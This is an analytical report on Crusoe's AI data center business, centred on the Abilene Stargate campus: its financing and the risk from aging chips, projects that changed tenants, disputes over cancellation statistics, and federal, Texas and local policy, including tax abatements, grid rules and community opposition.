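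That reaction matters for Abilene because the owners of a new building usually replace the construction loan with longer-term debt. On $9.6 billion, each extra percentage point of interest costs $96 million a year. But the trouble in New Mexico started with permits and a gas pipeline, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI no longer wants the computing. Hoffman (2026), in *AI’s financial Jenga towers start to wobble*, explains that a delay can still hurt lenders because the deals combine loans, insurance and payments tied to construction milestones, and one missed milestone can expose the backers to losses.

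The companies around Crusoe also have stakes in one another. Nvidia sells the chips that go into Crusoe's buildings, invested in Crusoe in September 2026, and reportedly considered taking over the Abilene expansion, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026). Microsoft, which did take it over, owns about 27% of OpenAI. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft would lose money on its OpenAI shares just as demand for its new building was also in doubt.

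Crusoe has at least one large customer outside this circle. The trading firm Jane Street has signed a five-year contract worth about $13 billion for Crusoe's cloud service, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Mubadala-Backed Crusoe Raises More Than $3B at $30B Valuation*. The contract is less than a tenth of Crusoe's total contracted value.

### Chips that age faster than the lease

The landlords at Abilene are due 15 years of rent, but the chips lose value much sooner. Epoch AI projects that by November 2027 the Abilene expansion will have 1.48 million H100-equivalents on 672 MW of IT power, at a cost of $25.5 billion, or about $17,200 per H100-equivalent. The figure for the campus next door, completed a year earlier, is $30,600. One new generation of Nvidia chips therefore cuts the cost of computing by about 44%, which gives an idea of how fast older chips lose value.

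A rough calculation shows who would bear the loss. Suppose that money costs 7% a year, that the owners pay off the buildings over 15 years and the chips over five, and that electricity costs $50 per megawatt-hour:

| Yearly cost of the Abilene campus | |
|---|---|
| Buildings | $1.6 billion |
| Chips and other equipment | $4.0 billion |
| Electricity | $0.5 billion |
| Total | $6.1 billion |

OpenAI's estimated $8 billion a year would more than cover this. If OpenAI stopped paying at the end of 2027 and Oracle had to rent out the chips for 44% less, Oracle would take in about $4.5 billion a year. That would easily cover rent and electricity, so Oracle could keep running the campus, but it would lose about $1.6 billion a year on the chips. The loss would be smaller if computing were scarce, since old chips can rent for high prices when new ones are hard to get.

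Aging chips are therefore a serious risk for Oracle but only an indirect one for the banks that lent money for the buildings. A new tenant could also install newer chips, though it might have to change the cooling and power equipment. The size of the campus may be a greater problem for the landlords. Crusoe says OpenAI trained its Astra model at Abilene, but few companies train models that large. Serving finished models to users takes far fewer chips, and Crusoe's chief executive told the Wall Street Journal that using a site like Abilene for that "can be a bit of overkill", Dina reports.

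### Projects that changed hands

Several of Crusoe's projects have lost a customer or changed hands, which makes them a useful test of demand.

OpenAI and Oracle dropped the Abilene expansion in March 2026. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of computing infrastructure, said the company had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere and had more than half a dozen sites under development. OpenAI might have said the same if it were short of money. But by March 27 Microsoft had taken the project, which includes two buildings and a 900 MW power plant (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want*). The search for a new tenant took weeks, and Meta had reportedly been interested too.

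The Wyoming project is a worse sign for Crusoe, though not for the industry. Crusoe and the energy company Tallgrass announced the project, with 1.8 GW of planned capacity, in July 2025. In June 2026 Crusoe said it had paused construction at the customer's request, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026). *Crusoe claimed it "paused" a plan to build a Wyoming data center* (Collins, 2026) attributes the pause to Crusoe's failure to win customers, including Google.

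In *Google疑虑致Crusoe被迫退出，怀俄明州AI数据中心项目并未终止*, 杨 relays a more specific explanation from Bloomberg's sources, that Google wanted the computing but had doubts about Crusoe's costs and schedule. The local utility, Black Hills, said the project had never paused and would open in early 2028 without Crusoe. Oracle had turned the site down earlier because it doubted the plan for supplying power, and it reportedly didn't want to work with Crusoe on data centers beyond the first Stargate site.

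Google had bought the site by November 6 for an undisclosed price. Crusoe described the sale as the completion of its work on permits and power. Dunya News' *Google acquires Wyoming data center site from AI infrastructure firm Crusoe* (2026) puts Google's planned investment in the state at $17 billion. If Bloomberg's sources are right, a customer rejected the builder but kept the project, which is nearly the opposite of what one would expect in a glut of data centers.

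Google also took control of Crusoe's project near Goodnight, Texas, though Crusoe remains the developer there. *Google's Goodnight Data Centers* (Trinetti, 2026) describes six planned buildings with about 1 GW of IT power and $3.6 billion of construction so far. Google used a synthetic lease led by Bank of America, under which Google controls the property but its financiers own it on paper. Regulators have approved 525 MW of grid power, but a proposed 933 MW gas plant has unresolved problems with permits and water. If the campus ends up smaller than planned, the reason is more likely to be a shortage of electricity than of customers.

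Meta has signed deals with Crusoe for about 1.6 GW of capacity in Childress, Texas, and Warrenton, Missouri, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe* (Stan, 2026). In October, Crusoe filed plans for two West Texas data centers worth $4.8 billion, and *West Texas is getting another huge data center campus* (Udinmwen, 2026) names Meta as a possible tenant.

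In June, Crusoe said it had 4.9 GW under contract, including campuses in Texas and Missouri, according to Converge Digest's *Crusoe Nears 5 GW of Contracted AI Infrastructure Capacity*. The Abilene campus, its expansion, Goodnight and Meta's two sites come to about 4.7 GW, so the 4.9 GW probably already includes Meta's contracts. By November Crusoe had raised the figure to more than 6 GW. Its development pipeline of over 40 GW is much weaker evidence of demand, because it includes projects that no customer has agreed to pay for.

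### What replacement tenants can show

Microsoft took a building that OpenAI didn't want, which shows that OpenAI was not the only company willing to pay for it. This counts against a shortage of demand for computing in 2026, which would have forced Crusoe to cut the price or leave the land empty.

A long list of interested tenants protects Crusoe well against trouble at one company, but it is weaker evidence against a bubble because it offers little protection against a mistake the tenants all share. Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all betting that AI will earn far more in a few years than it does now. If each had a one-in-ten chance of giving up its data centers, and their decisions were independent, all four would give up together only once in 10,000 cases. If all four instead relied on the same forecast of AI revenue, and that forecast had a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, they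 would all give up in one case out of ten.

Microsoft, Google and Meta have large incomes from software and advertising, so they could keep paying rent on buildings they regretted leasing, and their shareholders would bear most of the loss. OpenAI has no such income, and Oracle has the lowest credit rating of the large cloud companies. If AI investments disappointed all these companies, lenders to the Abilene campus would be at greater risk than lenders to Microsoft's buildings next door. Finance professionals cited by Huxiu think a wider credit crisis is unlikely because data center debt is small compared with the American economy and regulators watch banks more closely than they did before 2008.

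### The cancellation statistics

The claim that developers won't build what they announce became popular in April 2026. Bloomberg reported that about 12 GW of new US data centers were due that year but only about 5 GW was under construction. Other outlets turned this into a claim that half of the year's data centers faced delay or cancellation.

In the SemiAnalysis article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that both numbers are misleading. The two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Most of the missing projects were announcements without financing, grid studies or equipment orders, and could not have opened in 2026. Over six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by only about 1% for hyperscalers' data centers and by less than 5% for rented ones.

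Knuhtsen and colleagues accept that serious projects slip. They expect the New Mexico Stargate site to open in 2029, although Oracle had promised customers capacity there in the first half of 2027. They consider a project credible once it has at least two of land, a definite source of power, and permits. Crusoe's Wyoming site shows why a signed customer should be on that list too. Crusoe had local approvals and a plan for power there but still lost the project.

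SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this question, because it sells the forecasts that the article defends, and it became an investor in Crusoe three months after the article was published. Still, the short delay at Abilene is consistent with the article's general account.

Even if SemiAnalysis is right, there could be a bubble. Cancelled projects reduce the supply of computing, which helps keep prices up. The worst outcome for investors is that developers finish nearly all their projects and customers then need much less computing.

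### The dot-com comparison

Investors in the late 1990s also paid for enormous networks before the customers arrived. Nesov estimates that the largest projects of that boom, by the fiber-optic companies Global Crossing and Level 3, cost $10 billion to $14 billion each, or $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars. The Abilene campus has cost $31.2 billion, more than either.

The campus's size alone doesn't make it a worse investment. Nesov points out that a single hyperscaler can now afford to invest about $80 billion a year, three to four times the cost of the largest dot-com projects. Such a company can survive a bad investment that would have ruined a fiber company. The comparison is less reassuring for the Abilene campus, because the money has to come from OpenAI through Oracle.

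Nesov also considers what would happen if AI failed to improve enough to justify further growth in spending. In that case, many AI developers and cloud companies would go bankrupt or cease to matter around 2029 or 2030, and investment would then grow again from a lower level. Under this scenario, a data center could remain in use after the companies that paid for it failed, and its next owner could buy it for much less than it cost to build.

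## Crusoe and US government policy on building AI data centers

Private companies financed the Abilene campus, but politicians have presented it as a national achievement. Think tanks cite projects like it when they argue for industrial policy, meaning government efforts to develop a particular industry in a particular country. The campus has benefited from some tools of industrial policy much more than others.

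| Tool | What the Abilene campus received |
|---|---|
| Direct funding | No known federal grant, loan or loan guarantee |
| Tax relief | Property tax abatements from the city and county |
| Permits | A Texas air permit for the gas plant, approved in six days |
| Land and grid access | Land leased from Lancium, a private company that also developed the substations; a connection to the ERCOT grid |
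| Political endorsement | The White House announcement of Stargate |

### The White House announcement

On January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration, Donald Trump announced Stargate with Larry Ellison of Oracle, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Trump (2025), in *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, promised to help through emergency declarations and to make it easy for companies to generate power at their own data centers, and predicted more than 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately". Ellison said that the project would be impossible without Trump and that the first data centers were already under construction in Texas. PBS's *Trump expected to announce $500 billion in investments for AI infrastructure* noted that all three executives credited Trump with the project, though it dated back to 2024.

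Crusoe had broken ground seven months earlier. In November 2024, the Texas Economic Development Council (2024) described a $3.4 billion development of 998,000 square feet, about the size of two of today's buildings, which a Fortune 100 company was due to lease. Federal policy under Trump therefore can't explain why the first two buildings exist.

The case is less clear for the other six buildings, because Crusoe started them in March 2025, after Trump took office. Son said that SoftBank would not have committed to Stargate if Trump had lost the election. But SoftBank is not among the campus's known owners or lenders. Lancium was also already building the 1 GW substation that the larger campus needed, according to the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), the city's economic development agency. A supportive White House may have made Oracle and the banks more confident, but there is no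 direct evidence that it changed their decisions.

### Federal measures since July 2025

On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which recommended faster environmental reviews, more use of federal land and a stronger grid, among other things. The same day Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It replaced an order on AI infrastructure that Joe Biden had signed a week before the Stargate announcement. A data center qualifies for help if it adds more than 100 MW of demand or if its sponsor commits at least $500 million. The Abilene campus is far above both thresholds, but most of the help is useful only to projects that need a decision from a federal agency.

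| Federal measure | Possible effect on a private site on the Texas grid |
|---|---|
| Faster environmental reviews | None, unless the site needs a federal permit, federal land or federal money |
| Loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements | Real, if agencies offer them |
| Changes to rules under the Clean Air Act | Real for onsite gas plants, since Texas permits have to satisfy federal air law |
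| Simpler permits for work in streams and wetlands | Real only if construction affects federally protected waters |
| Leases on federal land | None |

Federal financial support could matter most. Under the order, officials presume that aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not give the government enough control to require an environmental review, so a company could receive a large subsidy without one. Federal rules for connecting data centers to the grid would have less effect in Abilene, because the ERCOT grid lies within Texas and is largely outside the federal energy regulator's authority.

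The order also came too late to do much for the Abilene campus, which was already well under way. A tax law that Trump signed earlier that month may have been worth more. It lets companies deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment in the first year, instead of spreading the deduction over several years. If all of Oracle's roughly $16 billion of equipment at Abilene qualified, the deduction would reduce its first-year tax bill by up to:

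$16 billion × 21% corporate tax rate = $3.4 billion

Most of that is tax deferred rather than permanently saved, and Oracle would need enough taxable profit to use it. Equipment buyers in many industries get the benefit, so it subsidizes investment in general rather than AI specifically.

The federal land program has moved more slowly than Crusoe did. In July 2025 the U.S. Department of Energy selected four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. A year later it chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop the Kentucky site, a former uranium enrichment plant, as a $100 billion complex with its own gas power, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reports that the contractor Amentum was to negotiate a lease in South Carolina for a data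 center with 2 GW of onsite generation. The department had also announced a project in Ohio, which was not one of the original four sites. But in Tennessee the department was not accepting the proposals it had asked for, Pounds reported in August 2026 in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

The department took about a year to get from choosing sites to choosing developers, roughly as long as Crusoe took to get from breaking ground to powering two buildings. The comparison somewhat favors Crusoe, since Lancium had begun preparing the Abilene site more than two years before Crusoe arrived.

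### What Texas and Abilene contributed

Local policy on the site began well before Stargate. Area Development's *Lancium Plans Abilene, Texas, Data Center-Bitcoin Campus* (2021) describes Lancium's December 2021 plan for a campus of about 800 acres for Bitcoin mining and other computing. Much of the later deal depended on bringing the land inside the city limits, where Abilene could tax it. The Texas Economic Development Council (2025) credits four years of local negotiation with producing the first tax abatements the city and county had granted in more than a decade.

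An abatement cancels part of a property owner's tax for a set period. The Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025) estimates that, even with the abatement, the eight buildings will bring the city $22.6 million a year for 20 years, or $452 million. The annual sum equals nearly a third of the city's budgeted property tax revenue. It is only about 0.05% of the $47 billion that the corporation expects companies to invest, far below an ordinary Texas city tax rate. The abatement explains part of that gap, and chips lose value quickly, which probably explains some of the rest.

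The promised jobs grew much more slowly than the investment. In 2021, Lancium planned to create 57 jobs and invest $2.4 billion over 20 years. The November 2024 project was to create 100 jobs, and the full campus is to create 400. Investment per job rose from $42 million to about $118 million. Data centers employ many people during construction but few once they are running.

Texas's fast permits and early grid access probably mattered more to Crusoe than the city's tax relief, because opening early is worth so much. The state has since tightened its rules for connecting large users. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, applies to sites that want 75 MW or more. To discourage speculative requests, it requires developers to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the land and disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas. Sites that connect after 2025 must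 also let operators cut their power before a grid emergency forces wider blackouts, and ERCOT can call on their backup generators.

The first buildings at Abilene connected before that cutoff. The newer 1 GW substation was still unfinished in March 2026, so whether the emergency rules cover the rest of the campus depends on how regulators date its connection. A new Crusoe site in Texas would have to comply with the rules.

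### The public cost of a job

Critics of tax breaks argue that data centers create too few permanent jobs to justify them. A 2026 agreement with Haskell County, north of Abilene, gives the clearest terms for a Crusoe project. The county will waive its property tax on the project for ten years, except the portion that repays county debt. The abatement covers buildings and servers, including replacement servers. In return, the project must create at least 50 full-time jobs and make a yearly payment of $10 million or 25% of the county tax otherwise due on the buildings, whichever is greater.

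Whether this is a good deal for the county depends on the project's size. Suppose the canceled tax rate is 0.6%. On a $1 billion project, the minimum in the agreement, the ordinary tax would be $6 million a year, so the county would do better with the $10 million payment. Now suppose that the project is worth $10 billion, half of it buildings and half equipment:

| | Per year |
|---|---|
| Ordinary county tax on $10 billion | $60 million |
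| Payment under the agreement | $10 million |
| Tax given up | $50 million |

If taxable value stayed constant, the county would give up $500 million over ten years, or $10 million for each of the 50 jobs. The actual figure would be lower because servers lose taxable value quickly. The company must also pay the county $10 million by June 2027 for emergency and public services, and it can't recover that money if it cancels the project. It owes another $600,000 a year for each phase that receives the abatement. If it creates too few jobs, this yearly payment rises in proportion.

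The usual defense of abatements is that a county gives up nothing if the company would otherwise have built elsewhere. The Haskell agreement includes a declaration that the project would not go ahead without the abatement, but this is weak evidence because the company had every reason to make the declaration and can withdraw without liability until the end of 2030. The defense is stronger in Abilene, where the land was originally outside the city. If Lancium had built there without joining the city, Abilene would have collected no city property tax from the campus.

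State tax relief could cost more than either local deal. Texas exempts data centers that meet certain investment and job thresholds from its 6.25% sales tax on equipment. If all of Oracle's $16 billion of equipment at Abilene qualified, the exemption would be worth $1 billion, or $2.5 million for each of the 400 promised jobs.

### Crusoe's own part in policy

Crusoe's known federal lobbying began with its old business. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Crusoe Energy* shows that the company registered to lobby on reducing gas flaring and on energy technology for cryptocurrency and data processing. Up to early 2024, its lobbyists contacted the House of Representatives, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Bureau of Land Management. The lobbyists included former senior aides to members of Congress from both parties. Congress.wiki's *Crusoe Technologies fka Crusoe Energy* lists later lobbying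 on worker training, trade, tax and the use of stranded energy for AI data centers. Neither record connects the lobbying to a decision about the Abilene campus.

Crusoe is not known to have testified to Congress about the campus. It is also unclear whether the company contributed to the AI Action Plan. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* a request for ideas counts 10,068 responses, but the total doesn't show whether Crusoe sent one. Politicians have visited the site, including Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who attended the opening event in September 2025.

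In its own announcement of that opening, Crusoe said the campus would advance American leadership in AI and help the country "win the AI race". The campus did add a large amount of computing in the US. But it would have changed America's position only if OpenAI had lacked a good alternative in the US, and OpenAI was developing more than half a dozen other sites by March 2026. Crusoe's business also isn't purely national, since in October 2026 it announced a partnership to provide AI computing in Paraguay.

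### What policy proposals take from sites like Abilene

In its *Compute in America* series, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites Crusoe's original $3.4 billion venture as an example of the boom in private data center construction. IFP argues that the US needs to be able to build 5 GW computing clusters by about 2030, even if they span several campuses. Otherwise, it expects developers to go abroad for power and the US to lose income, oversight of powerful models and some protection against their theft.

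IFP considered onsite generation the most practical way to reach that goal, because new transmission lines and power plant connections could take ten years. Abilene's early use of gas fits that advice, but its 1 GW substation was ready in about 25 months. IFP also warned that building in America would achieve little if foreign spies could steal the models, and it called for government help with security. The July 2025 order speeds up construction but sets no security standard for the sites it helps.

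CSIS wants federal officials to organize permitting and emergency powers around "speed-to-power", the time a data center waits for electricity. It cites Abilene as a site supplied by onsite gas and by solar and batteries elsewhere on the Texas grid. It also praises Texas for easy permits, plentiful land and its "connect and manage" policy, which lets a new power plant connect before the grid has room for all its output. The grid operator then reduces the plant's output when lines are full. Data centers in Northern Virginia, by contrast, can wait up to seven years for power. Abilene is better evidence for copying Texas's rules than for federal subsidies. Washington could encourage other regions to adopt those rules, since federal regulators oversee most grids outside Texas.

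Advocates of faster building often compare the US with China. Anthropic's July 2025 report noted that China added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, compared with several dozen GW in the US. China's additions were equivalent to nearly one Abilene campus a day. Much of this capacity was wind and solar, so China's total overstates the reliable power it gained, as does the American total. China installed about 277 GW of solar and 80 GW of wind that year, while the US installed 30 GW and 5 GW. Using the percentages that CSIS applies to American plants, these wind and solar additions provided about 63 GW of reliable capacity in China and less than 6 GW in the US.

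The gap is real, but it doesn't directly measure who leads in AI. US export controls have left Chinese developers short of advanced chips, and spare electricity can't fully make up for that. China also needs much of its new power for factories, homes and transport.

### Household bills, pollution and local opposition

Data centers can raise other people's electricity bills by pushing up wholesale prices or by requiring new lines that everyone pays for. The usual example is the sharp rise in capacity prices on the PJM grid, but Texas has no capacity market. Texas divides transmission costs largely by how much power each user draws during four summer peaks. A data center can shift costs to others by running its own generators during those peaks, and the gas plant at Abilene would make that possible. No public evidence shows whether the campus does this. Senate Bill 6 required regulators to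 review how Texas divides transmission costs.

A new data center can also lower other customers' bills if it pays a fair share of the grid's fixed costs. Legislation in Congress would direct states to consider new policies to protect other customers from rate increases. E&E News' *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge* reported in July 2026 that a House committee had approved the measure. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, opposed it because it singled out data centers among large electricity users.

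Objections about pollution apply to Crusoe more directly. In a case study for the business school INSEAD, Walzel (2026) describes Crusoe as a former climate start-up that now supports its data centers almost entirely with new gas generation. This description fits Crusoe's turbine orders better than the finished Abilene campus, which relies mainly on the grid. The expansion next door, with its 900 MW power plant, is a stronger example.

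Local opposition has grown quickly. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. No available evidence connects these votes to a Crusoe site, and they came too late to affect the Abilene campus.

Crusoe may have met local resistance in Virginia. *Crusoe: Abilene 2*, an entry in Baxtel's data center directory, links the company to Project Flash, a proposal in Franklin County that the county said in August 2026 would not proceed. The reason is unclear, so the county may not have refused it. Crusoe was not refused in Wyoming, where it had its approvals. It is considering another campus in Callaway County, Missouri, where the county has not yet decided whether to offer tax incentives.
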